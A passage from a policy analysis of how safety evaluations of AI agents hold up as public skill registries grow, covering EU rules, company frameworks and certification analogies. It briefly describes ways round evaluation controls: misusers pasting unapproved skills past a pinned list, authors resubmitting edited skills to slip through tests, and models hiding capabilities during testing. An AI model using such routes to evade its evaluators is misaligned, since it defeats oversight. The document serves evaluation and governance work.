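### When one skill uses up the whole margin

The formula assumes that the score rises steadily, but one skill can raise it all at once. In the cookbook example, the agent was 20 points below the threshold on release day. If public skills had been adding 2 points a month until then, the formula would have predicted that the result would last ten months, but *kitchen-units* raised the score from 40 to 90 after three weeks.

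Jumps of this size occur on real tasks. In SkillsBench, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4% on a task that involved replaying a language model's cache. If somebody had published such a skill the day after a test, the agent would have gone from almost never completing the task to almost always completing it. Yet the average over the benchmark's 87 tasks would have risen by only 1.1 points, so a developer watching the average would see almost no change in the margin. For dangerous capabilities, where one completed attack may be enough, evaluators should set a margin for each task or kind of harm as well as for the whole suite.

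Jumps need a different calculation. Suppose that skills strong enough to cross the threshold on their own appear at random, once a year on average. The chance that none appears within T months is

P = e^(−T/12)

If skills that raise an agent's capabilities beyond the margin appear at an average rate of one a year, the chance that an assessment still holds after six months is 61%. To keep that chance at 90%, the developer would have to test again every 38 days. A wider margin makes such skills rarer, but the developer still has to choose how much risk to accept between tests, and the rate of one a year is as hard to estimate as r. Testing the agent with a best-case skill accounts for some of these jumps in capability in advance.

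### Cheaper ways to test again

Testing every 38 days is feasible only if each round costs much less than the first. Laws and company frameworks sometimes specify what triggers a new assessment, but an evaluator can run a smaller test in between.

Reassessment costs much less if it reruns only the tasks the agent failed, using only skills that are new or changed since the last snapshot. Reliable successes don't need repeating. Comparing hashes of the skill folders shows which skills have changed. Suppose an agent failed 35 of 60 tasks and the registry gained 4,522 listings, as ClawHub did between June 22 and July 14. Running every new skill once on every failed task would take about 158,000 runs and cost about $49,000 at the earlier price of 31 cents a run. A shortlist of 20 new skills for each task, with three runs each, would take 2,100 runs and cost about $650.

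Testing each new skill by itself would have missed *kitchen-units*, which helps only alongside *card-reader*. The evaluator can catch this by adding each new skill to the best old set. That test could still miss two new skills that help only as a pair, an old skill whose folder hasn't changed but whose script now downloads a better library, or an old skill that a new version of the harness finds more easily. Tasks that the agent passes occasionally also belong in the rerun, since a skill could raise a 10% success rate to 90%.

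A second tool is a *core set*, a small group of tasks the evaluator reruns each time with the same skills and the same old snapshot. It shows whether anything besides the registry has changed. If the core set score falls by about 5 points, as one configuration's score did in the SkillSeek tests when more trials ran at once, a flat score on the new skills may hide a gain of the same size. The core set can't show the effect of new skills, since it excludes them, and it becomes less useful if its tasks leak into training data. Adding a few fresh tasks each round would help detect such leaks.

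Between rounds, evaluators can watch download counts and incident reports. This takes little effort, but the ClawHub data suggest that these signals are poor. Most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads in the March crawl, but the median in June was 515, so an alarm set at 500 downloads in March would have gone off for about half the registry by June. The top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so popularity mostly identifies general-purpose tools, and a skill that helps with one rare, dangerous task may never have many users.

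Xiong and Zhang also tested whether downloads, stars, versions and file counts were associated with a listing remaining visible. None of the seven associations held across the time periods they studied, and the one for downloads reversed direction. These results are a reason to avoid building a fixed score from such data, although the tests measured visibility rather than capability.

Comments and scanner warnings add little. About 78% of ClawHub listings in June had neither a star nor a comment. Three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. In a sample that two people reviewed, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought should be flagged. The scanners look for danger to the person who installs a skill, so they may pass one that makes an agent better at harming others. Incident reports are more relevant and are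 a good reason to test at once, but they arrive after somebody has used the capability, so testing should not wait for one.

The release of a stronger model is probably a more useful trigger for reassessment, because it can improve older agents at once and its date is public.

Published work has repeated parts of this process. Xiong and Zhang examined the same registry at three dates but ran no agents. SkillsBench has results for two versions, but its tasks and models changed between them, so the difference in results doesn't measure the monthly gain. Measuring r would require running the same agent on the same tasks against successive snapshots of a registry.

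Those snapshots may not be available later. The public repository that held ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and the site stopped returning the text of comments. An evaluator who plans to test again in six months has to save a full copy now.

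## What do laws and developers' frameworks require evaluators to test with?

A developer's legal obligations and published commitments determine whether it has to save such a copy, or test with public skills at all. The rules mostly refer to tools, *scaffolding* (roughly, the harness) and integrations. The European Union's code for the most advanced models has some of the most detailed rules on testing, but neither it nor the passages on tools in Meta's framework mention skills or registries. Evaluators therefore have to work out how general wording applies to a registry that strangers keep adding to.

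### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by fining providers.

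The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* covers testing. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published it in July 2025, months before Anthropic presented the Agent Skills format. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold.

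The chapter covers models and not complete AI systems, but in its recitals signatories commit to considering, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software that people may build a model into. The glossary also counts copies of a model with access to different tools as different versions of it, and "model" normally covers all the versions that together create the risk. On that reading, a model with registry search and the same model without it are two versions, and a developer can't assess only the version without it.

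### What testers have to put around the model

An appendix on elicitation sets the level of effort. Signatories have to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to keep a test from understating the model, and to reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do. The appendix gives examples such as adapting the scaffolding and tools, allowing more computation per answer, fine-tuning and better prompts. It also sets two minimum conditions:

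- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the risk scenario they are studying.
- The test setup must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

Expected use includes any integration that the developer plans or is considering. It also includes integrations that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. So if agents such as OpenClaw already connect similar models to ClawHub, a company that sells access to a model has to test for that use too, even if it has no agent product.

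The two conditions call for different tests. Letting the agent search for its own skills is a fair imitation of expected use, while loading hand-picked skills is closer to what a determined misuser could arrange. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the two tests differed by about 15 points. A developer that reports only the score from the first test has arguably met only the condition on expected use.

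The chapter gives no numbers in its condition on misusers, and developers write the risk scenarios themselves. It is much more specific about outsiders trying to steal the model, whom it describes as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Without similar guidance for elicitation, a developer could assume a lone novice with the $36 that Wei and colleagues allowed their imagined adversary, or a professional team that tries thousands of skill sets, and the two assumptions would produce very different scores.

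The phrase "state of the art" partly makes up for the lack of numerical requirements. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. Researchers now routinely compare agents with and without skills, and SkillsBench measured an average gain of 16.6 points from skills. If an agent can install skills, a test that leaves them out would be hard to defend as state of the art.

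Testing teams must also get adequate time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. At the pace ClawHub grew this summer, a snapshot taken on the first day of testing would be missing several thousand skills by the end of those four weeks.

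The chapter requires results that others can reproduce and that hold outside the test environment. It doesn't rank these requirements, so the safest course is to test against both a frozen copy of the registry and the live one.

### Allowing for changes after the test

Signatories define risk levels by what a model can do, then decide whether the risk is acceptable with a *safety margin* included. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, the chance that testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities, and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

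This is the European rule closest to the margin discussed in the previous section, but the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" to the risk and gives no formula. The reference to past accuracy suggests one source of evidence. A developer could use today's public skills to retest a model it released a year ago, then compare the result with the score it reported at release. The difference shows how much margin that model needed, though a newer model may gain more or less from the same skills.

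After release, signatories must monitor the model for information that could change their judgment of the risk. Example methods include bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and forums for patterns of use. A skill registry fits the description of a software repository well. Signatories must consider these methods but may choose others. A company that sells its own agent must monitor the model as part of that agent.

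Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than an earlier one. With this access, outsiders could keep testing an agent against new skills after its developer moves on to the next model.

### What triggers a new assessment in Europe

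Before a release, signatories send the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, a Model Report that justifies the decision to proceed. They have to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The European Commission chapter gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer itself listed as undermining its case has come about.
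- The model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances* (what its setup and surroundings let it do) have changed materially, for instance through "access to additional tools".
- The way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

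If a signatory's deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the signatory must finish the new assessment before users get the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office a new report at least every six months, based on a full assessment, though it can reuse the parts that still hold. It can skip this report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies.

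The words "reasonable grounds to believe" make the update rule depend heavily, in practice, on how seriously the developer takes its monitoring. A developer usually learns that a new skill has raised the score only by running the agent with it, so one that never reruns its tests will rarely have grounds to believe anything has changed.

The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" has a similar weakness. A model can qualify if, among other things, it scores no higher than an already assessed model on lightweight benchmarks, and it then needs no outside evaluators or six-monthly reports. But skills can change which model scores higher. In the OpenHands harness on SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM 5.1 by 13 points without skills and trailed it by about 4 with them. A company would normally compare two of its own models, so this pair only illustrates the problem. The exemption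 also requires that no known difference could foreseeably raise the risk materially, but a developer that ran the benchmarks without skills wouldn't know about a difference like this.

### Meta's framework

Company frameworks are policies that developers write for themselves, and several now have legal effects. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta rates each model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical, and deploys a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

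Meta commits to testing a model as part of a system, with the scaffolding and tools available in the planned deployment, to capture "the upper bound of risk". It also prepares the version under test to account for tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" that could make the model more capable. A public skill registry is surely part of that ecosystem, even for a product that doesn't search one.

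Agents under test get scaffolding optimized for the task and a generous token budget, up to the maximum context length or the point where performance stops improving. Reviewers read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. When Meta tests the safeguards on a closed model, it assumes attackers have API access and use state-of-the-art elicitation, including in-context learning, which covers the instructions in a skill. For a model with public weights or a fine-tuning service, it assumes they can also train the model further.

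A skill might need to improve an agent only slightly to move it past Meta's cybersecurity threshold. Meta rates a model as moderate or lower if its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, stays below 75% in every category of simple capture-the-flag exercise. If all the exercises in a category were equally hard and the attempts independent, 75% would correspond to a success rate of about 13% per attempt, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. An agent that succeeded in 10% of attempts would then have a pass@10 of 65% and be rated moderate or lower. If a skill raised its success rate to 15%, its pass@10 would be 80%, and Meta would provisionally rate it high pending harder and more realistic tests.

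With 50 exercises run once each, a gain of five percentage points is two or three extra passes, which could easily be due to chance. Running each exercise ten times makes the test more sensitive to small gains, which helps when testing whether a skill matters. But it also means that a test without skills could easily put an agent in the wrong band, and Meta would then have no reason to run the harder tests.

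Meta publishes a *preparedness report* assessing each new frontier model. It publishes another when it releases an existing model with significant changes, such as new tools, agent scaffolding or code execution, that materially increase the model's capabilities in the three risk areas. It also promises to update a report promptly if circumstances change enough to materially alter the assessment, for example after a major incident or when the model is deployed with more affordances.

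But Meta also presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after non-material changes, including minor tool integrations, even if these somewhat raise its capabilities. This is sensible for ordinary product updates, which would otherwise require a new report every week. Some skills, though, like *kitchen-units*, help only in combination. If Meta judged additions one at a time, each could look non-material even though the set crossed a threshold.

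### What other companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a promise to elicit a model's full capabilities among the features that company policies share, along with timelines for when and how often to evaluate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and found that these promises differ greatly in detail.

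The review used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. A criterion scores 0% if the policy never mentions it and 100% if the policy meets it to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria concern the questions here:

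| Company | Matching attackers' elicitation (%) | How often it evaluates (%) | Allowing for post-training enhancements (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 90 | 0 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| Microsoft | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| G42 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Magic | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 0 | 10 |
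| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, on post-training enhancements, is the closest to skills because it covers what people add to a finished model, such as fine-tuning or better scaffolding. No company scored above 50% on it, and the median was 5%. The companies had thought much more about how to bring out a model's full abilities during a test than about what might happen to the model afterwards. The gap is clearest at OpenAI, which had the top score for elicitation and zero for how often it would evaluate.

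These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues also note that a policy can score well on a criterion while the process it describes is poor. Anthropic's scores describe version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which counted widely accessible enhancements when judging a model's capabilities and set evaluation intervals by both time and computation. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026, so its high scores may not describe its current policy. Meta's scores predate version 2 of its framework, which lists tool-related triggers.

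The instruction to connect a model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" appears to come from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Taken literally, it would require evaluators of an agent with a skill registry to look for the best available set of skills, so testing with the default set would not be enough. Microsoft has since revised the document. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes new capability thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation, and anyone relying on the older sentence should first check that the revision keeps it.

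Microsoft's 2025 text also had the clearest schedule for this problem. Stelling and colleagues report that the company committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and tooling had improved them. A growing registry needs this kind of test, though six months is a long interval when ClawHub nearly doubled in three months during the spring. Google DeepMind's framework was much less definite, with safety cases that "may be updated" if the company thinks monitoring after release makes it necessary.

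### California's use of company frameworks

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

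In California, a developer's obligation to test with skills therefore depends largely on what it chose to write in its framework. A company that promises to connect a model to whichever tools maximize its performance could face a penalty for ignoring public registries, while one that promises only "appropriate" elicitation would be much harder to fault. The law could discourage the specific promises most useful to outsiders, unless regulators or customers push for them. The European chapter partly avoids this problem by setting minimum conditions that don't depend on each company's wording.

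### The answers side by side

The Microsoft and Anthropic rows in this table describe their 2025 texts, mostly as Stelling and colleagues summarize them.

| Text | Tools and scaffolding | Matching misusers | Improvements after release | Trigger for a new assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU chapter (European Commission) | Match expected use, including integrations common for similar models | Match the misusers in each risk scenario | Safety margin of an "appropriate" size | Material change in tools, use or integrations; incidents; every six months for the most capable models |
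| Meta, version 2 | Tools for the planned deployment and in the current ecosystem | Attackers vary with the type of release | Testing aims for the upper bound of risk, with updates if circumstances change | Release with materially stronger tools; major incident; more affordances |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Probably "whichever tools and plugins" work best | Match realistic attackers | Re-evaluation covers fine-tuning and tooling | At least every six months |
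| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Some elicitation methods listed | Match realistic attackers | Counts widely accessible enhancements | Fixed intervals and growth in computation |

### One release under these texts

Suppose a developer that has signed the European code releases a new model, its most capable, inside its own agent. The agent comes with a finder skill that searches a public registry and installs the skills the user approves. In its safety case, the developer uses a cybersecurity score to argue that the model is incapable of causing serious harm.

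The developer planned this integration, so it clearly must test the model with equivalent access to tools, and a score without skills can't be the only evidence. Its margin must allow for improvements after the test. Its Model Report must describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities and what they assumed about its use in larger systems. After release, the developer must monitor the whole agent, not only the model. If it had released the agent without the finder and added it later, the addition would count as a change of version under the glossary's treatment of tool access. A material gain in capability would then require a new assessment before users got the feature.

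A stranger's new skill seems to fall under the sentence even if it isn't "access to additional tools", because the sentence gives additional tools only as an example of a change in capabilities or affordances. A skill that raises the score from 40 to 90 changes the agent's capabilities, and a script that connects the agent to a new service is close to being a tool anyway. In the terms used by Jiang and colleagues, though, a skill isn't a tool, because it explains how to use tools. A developer could also claim that the agent's access hasn't changed, because it could install skills from the first day. Even if the sentence applies, the word "materially" means that the developer doesn't have to reassess for every upload.

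The same dispute affects the six-monthly report. A developer might skip it, claiming that nothing has changed because the weights and harness are the same. That argument would be weak if thousands of new skills had become available in those six months, but the developer makes the initial judgment, and the AI Office would have to challenge it.

How thoroughly testers should search the registry is also debatable. The condition on misusers suggests searching for the strongest skills, at least up to the budget of the scenario's attacker. It leaves open whether testers should include skills that moderators have removed, write best-case skills themselves, or test combinations. Since no standard method exists yet, a developer could defend several designs as state of the art.

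Under Meta's framework, the stranger's skill would not trigger a new preparedness report, because that requires Meta to release something. It could, however, count as a change in circumstances, after which Meta promises to update a report. Meta's testing would have covered the ecosystem as it was at the time, and the framework's wording on tools doesn't extend to the ecosystem three months later.

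Neither text specifies the date of the registry snapshot to test with or a way to calculate the margin. Neither makes clear what a developer must do about a skill that is useless alone but dangerous in combination, or how to report a score that is out of date by the time the assessment ends. The European chapter puts no duties on registry operators or skill authors, although they could remove a dangerous skill faster than a developer could retest its agent. It asks signatories to document how their model fits into other companies' systems only as far as they know about it. If a developer released only the model and another company added the registry search, the test conditions would depend on what the developer knew about that company's product.

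The developer can settle some of these questions itself. The European Commission chapter requires every Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would stop holding. A developer could write that its inability argument fails if any set of public skills raises the agent's score on a specified group of tasks above a specified threshold, and commit to checking this monthly against a fresh copy of the registry. If the score exceeds the threshold, the developer must update its report, whether or not a skill counts as a tool.

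## How do older certification schemes handle products that change after approval?

For decades, regulators of computer security products and medical devices have approved a product in one described state, then decided how far it can change before somebody has to examine it again. Evaluators of agents could borrow two of their methods, tying an approval to a fixed configuration and approving a set of future changes in advance.

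### What a security certificate covers

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for certifying the security of IT products. A developer pays an accredited laboratory to test a product against stated requirements. A national body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other member countries recognize.

The standard, Common Criteria (2022), calls the thing under test the *target of evaluation*. This can be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. Everything outside it belongs to the *operational environment*. For example, a database company could exclude from the target the remote client software that normally comes with its database. Under the standard, nobody should present an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

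The developer sets out the terms of the test in a *security target*, a document that lists the assets to protect, the threats to them, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security controls. Evaluators check the controls inside the target of evaluation but not those that the environment has to provide, partly because of the cost. The evaluation therefore shows only that the product should counter the listed threats if its surroundings match the assumptions.

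The *evaluated configuration* is the setup that the evaluators tested. A product's general manual may offer many settings, while the manual for the certified version may permit only one combination, or a few whose differences don't affect security. NIAP, the US certification body, issued a *Common Criteria Certificate* for iPhones running iOS 18 that applies only to that version and release in its evaluated configuration. A phone set up differently may be just as secure, but the certificate isn't evidence that it is.

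### Windows 2000 as tested and as used

In October 2002, the same body certified Microsoft's Windows 2000. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes the evaluated configurations as three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific hotfix, running on hardware from an approved list. The laboratory ran the full automated test suite on five setups, ranging from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts.

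The assumptions were much narrower than the tests. The computers had to be in a controlled building, and the administrators had to be competent and honest. Every machine on the network had to follow the same security rules under the same management. On a strict reading, an office PC that exchanged data with the outside world was no longer in the certified state.

The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002) made this criticism within days of the announcement. It quoted an unnamed security professional who thought Microsoft and the laboratory had acted honestly but called the tested setup "a far cry from most installations".

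Windows NT had earlier faced similar objections under an older set of US criteria. The National Security Agency gave an operating system a C2 rating only if the system and its hardware together prevented unauthorized people from starting the machine from a floppy disk. The two Compaq computers used for the test passed because their floppy drives were disabled, according to GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). The rating held only while the machine stayed off a network, according to The Register.

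Evaluators later widened the range of setups. For the next major version, Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* lists six, including servers and workstations in a network domain. But an administrator still had to follow a guide to reproduce one of them.

People still use certified products in ways that the evaluation did not cover. One of Apple's guides for its certified products lists two-factor authentication and the Siri voice assistant among "un-evaluated functionalities", though many owners use both every day. Apple discloses these limits, but a buyer who sees only the certificate could easily assume that it covers the phone as people normally use it. A developer could similarly report a score for an agent and list registry search as un-evaluated, although providers that follow the European code have to include planned integrations in the test.

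### When the developer changes a certified product

Common Criteria bodies use the term *assurance continuity* for the process of carrying a certificate over to a changed product. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the international rules on the subject, describes it step by step:

1. The developer identifies the certified version and the evidence behind its certificate, such as design documents, manuals and test records.
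2. The developer describes every change to the product or to the way it is built.
3. For each change, the developer goes through the evidence and works out which parts it affects.
4. The developer tests the changed product and records the findings in an *impact analysis report*.
5. The certification body reads the report and classifies the changes as minor or major.

Minor changes lead to *maintenance*, in which the certification body adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short report, usually without further laboratory testing. Major changes lead to *re-evaluation*, in which a laboratory tests the product again to support a new certificate, reusing results that still apply. Version 3.1 of the rules replaced the 2021 rules in 2024. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, follows that version and has the same two routes.

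Maintenance is routine for small updates. In March 2025, for example, US certifiers extended a security program's certificate from patch level 0.3 to 0.4 (CCEVS, *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0*, 2025).

Deciding whether a change is minor takes judgment, and CCDB concedes that there is no fixed method. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, because a very small change can undermine the evidence for the whole product, while a widespread change can leave that evidence intact. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, much as *kitchen-units* mattered only in combination.

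New functions usually need a new evaluation. Sun's Solaris 8 operating system received its certificate in November 2000. A later release supported larger servers that the original security target didn't cover, so it needed another evaluation, a Sun manager told The Register.

Under the 2021 rules, maintenance is also time-limited, generally to two years after certification, though a national body can lengthen or shorten that period. In Japan, approval of a maintenance request doesn't change the certificate's expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*. A developer there therefore can't extend an old evaluation indefinitely through a series of small updates.

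Maintenance doesn't cover attacks discovered after the original test. CCDB has a separate process for these, called *re-assessment*. The product stays the same, and the laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis and repeats attack tests where needed. The certificate holder decides whether to request a re-assessment and whether to publish the result. If the product fails and the holder keeps the report private, the certificate moves to an archive of certificates that are no longer valid. If the holder publishes the failure, the certificate stays valid, but buyers can see the lower level of resistance.

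### Patches in the European scheme

The European Union runs its own version of the scheme, called EUCC, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), wrote the distinction between minor and major changes into law. A change is minor if it "does not adversely impact" the assurance that the certificate expresses and major if it "may adversely impact" that assurance, so doubtful cases count as major.

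The amendment gives a patch for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which should lead to re-evaluation. Until the patched version is certified, users have to choose between running it uncertified and running the certified version with a known vulnerability.

EUCC deals with this by letting the developer include its patching process in the original certification. The laboratory examines how the developer produces patches and how the product installs them. After that, the developer can apply a patch under the approved process in three situations:

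- The patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, and the developer reports it to the certification body.
- The patch makes a minor change that the developer planned in advance, and the laboratory reviews it.
- The patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects. The developer can release it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The regulation gives the developer five working days to take these steps. The process works because one company writes all the patches and is responsible for them.

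The amended rules also make it easier to see what evaluators tested. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the security target with each certificate. A certification report has to give the version number of each evaluated component, the settings used in testing, the assumptions about use, and the threats that the product's tested functions don't counter. An agent's evaluator could adopt this list almost unchanged, counting skills as components.

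### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators also have to decide which changes need a new review. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a *510(k)*, a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must submit another 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use.

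FDA guidance from 2017 turns this rule into a series of questions about software. If a change only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its cleared specification, the manufacturer records its reasoning and needs no new submission. It does need one in any of these cases:

- The change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control.
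- The change adds or alters a safeguard against such harm.
- The change could significantly affect the clinical performance tied to the device's intended use.

The manufacturer makes this decision itself, whereas in Common Criteria the certification body classifies the change. In both systems, the reviewer has to assess the combined effect of several changes as well as each change alone.

This system is poorly suited to software that learns from data, because every round of retraining could affect the software's clinical performance. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which authorizes *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer can submit such a plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorized both, make the planned changes without another submission. The device must also be safe and effective without those changes. The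 FDA can require performance standards for the changed device, and notification if it doesn't work as intended under the plan.

The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that each plan have three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on images from another model of scanner, rather than a general promise to improve the software.

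The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The manufacturer must set the pass mark for each test in advance. If a change fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The *impact assessment* compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol deals with those risks. It also covers how the changes affect each other and what happens if the manufacturer makes them all.

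An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in 2020. The software coaches users in positioning an ultrasound probe to record images of the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how far the technical specifications can change before safety or effectiveness could be significantly affected. The protocol must also give the measures, pass marks and methods for testing changes within that limit. The manufacturer can improve the software within the limit using tests the FDA has already reviewed, but has to go back to the FDA for changes beyond it.

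The EU's test is similar. *Notified bodies*, the organizations that certify devices in Europe, must approve a change to a device they assess individually if the change could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Older devices on transitional certificates lose their transitional status after a "significant" change in design or intended purpose. EU guidance treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, but not a bug fix. The AI Act also allows a form of advance approval for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

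### Tying an approval to a list of skills

To apply the Common Criteria approach to an agent, an evaluator would first have to decide what belongs inside the boundary.

| Common Criteria | An agent that can load skills |
| --- | --- |
| Target of evaluation | One model version, one harness version, a set of permissions, and a list of skill folders identified by hash |
| Security target | The harmful tasks, the threshold, and the resources of the assumed misuser |
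| Evaluated configuration | The settings used in the test, including whether registry search was on |
| Operational environment | Registries, outside services and other software on the machine |
| Change to the product | A new model, harness, permission or entry on the list |
| Change in known attacks | A new public skill |

The harness can enforce the list by hashing each skill's folder before loading it and refusing any that doesn't match an approved entry. This is stricter than approving skills by name because it also excludes edited versions of an approved skill. The deployed skills then stay the same as the tested ones, apart from any libraries or online data that a script fetches when it runs.

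This arrangement suits an organization that chooses the skills for its own staff. For example, an insurer might give its claims agent 20 skills, make one administrator responsible for the list, and record every change. The evaluator then knows what to test, and someone has a duty to report changes.

Even then, testing the agent with the full list is not enough if users can remove skills. Common Criteria requires every permitted configuration to meet the requirements, and an agent can score higher with a skill removed, as the cookbook agent did without *house-style*. If staff can switch each of the 20 skills on or off, there are 1,048,576 possible sets. There is only one set if the harness always makes all 20 available, although the model can still choose which to open.

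Common Criteria handles optional parts in a similar way. Its example has two types of product, an operating system and a mobile device, and two optional features, Bluetooth and wireless networking. This gives six configurations to specify, counting only those with at least one feature. With 20 optional features there would be about 2.1 million, so a certifier of agents would have to limit the choices that users can make.

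Pinned lists have drawbacks for ordinary users too. If an author fixes a serious bug in an approved skill, the corrected folder has a new hash, so the harness will keep using the faulty version until someone approves the new one. EUCC's patch process addresses the same conflict.

### The administrator as the attacker

A bigger problem is that Common Criteria evaluators commonly assume administrators are trustworthy. In the Windows 2000 evaluation, NIAP assumed that ordinary users might try to get around the controls, but that administrators would want the certified setup and follow the manual to get it. A person who sets out to misuse an agent on their own computer is the administrator, and wants whichever setup works best for the attack.

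The effectiveness of a pinned list therefore depends on who controls the harness. If the agent runs on a user's own machine, the user can change the list. If the weights are public, a misuser can write a new harness. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can enforce the list, but the user can still paste the text of an unapproved skill into a message. If the agent accepts uploaded files and runs code, the user can also supply the skill's scripts.

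A pinned configuration can thus support claims about normal use. It keeps out malicious skills and stops agents from picking up new abilities unnoticed. It gives much weaker support to an inability argument, which has to hold against someone trying to get around the restriction. To support that argument with a pinned list, the developer would also have to limit how users can bring in outside instructions and code, and most of those limits would make the agent less useful.

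### Approving a class of skills in advance

A plan modeled on the FDA's would let the list of approved skills grow without a full assessment each time. For the cookbook agent, the description of modifications might cover skills for reading, converting and laying out recipes. The protocol might require the developer to test each candidate skill together with those already approved, on held-out tasks, and to reject it if the upper confidence limit on the score reached 60. The impact assessment would consider how the candidates work together.

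Running each candidate alone would not be enough, since *kitchen-units* would pass. It would also pass a rule that approved skills by their permissions.

The cost is manageable for a short list of skills. Running each of 60 tasks three times would take 180 runs per skill, or about $56 at the earlier price of 31 cents a run. Testing all of the roughly 1,400 new listings that ClawHub gained each week this summer would cost about $78,000 a week, not including tests of new skills in combination with each other.

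The chance of a wrong acceptance also grows with the number of tests. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of the skills that would take the agent over the threshold. If 20 such skills are tested, the chance that at least one is accepted is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A dishonest author could get the same odds by submitting one such skill 20 times with trivial edits, because chance affects each test separately. The protocol would need a rule that pools the results of near-identical versions.

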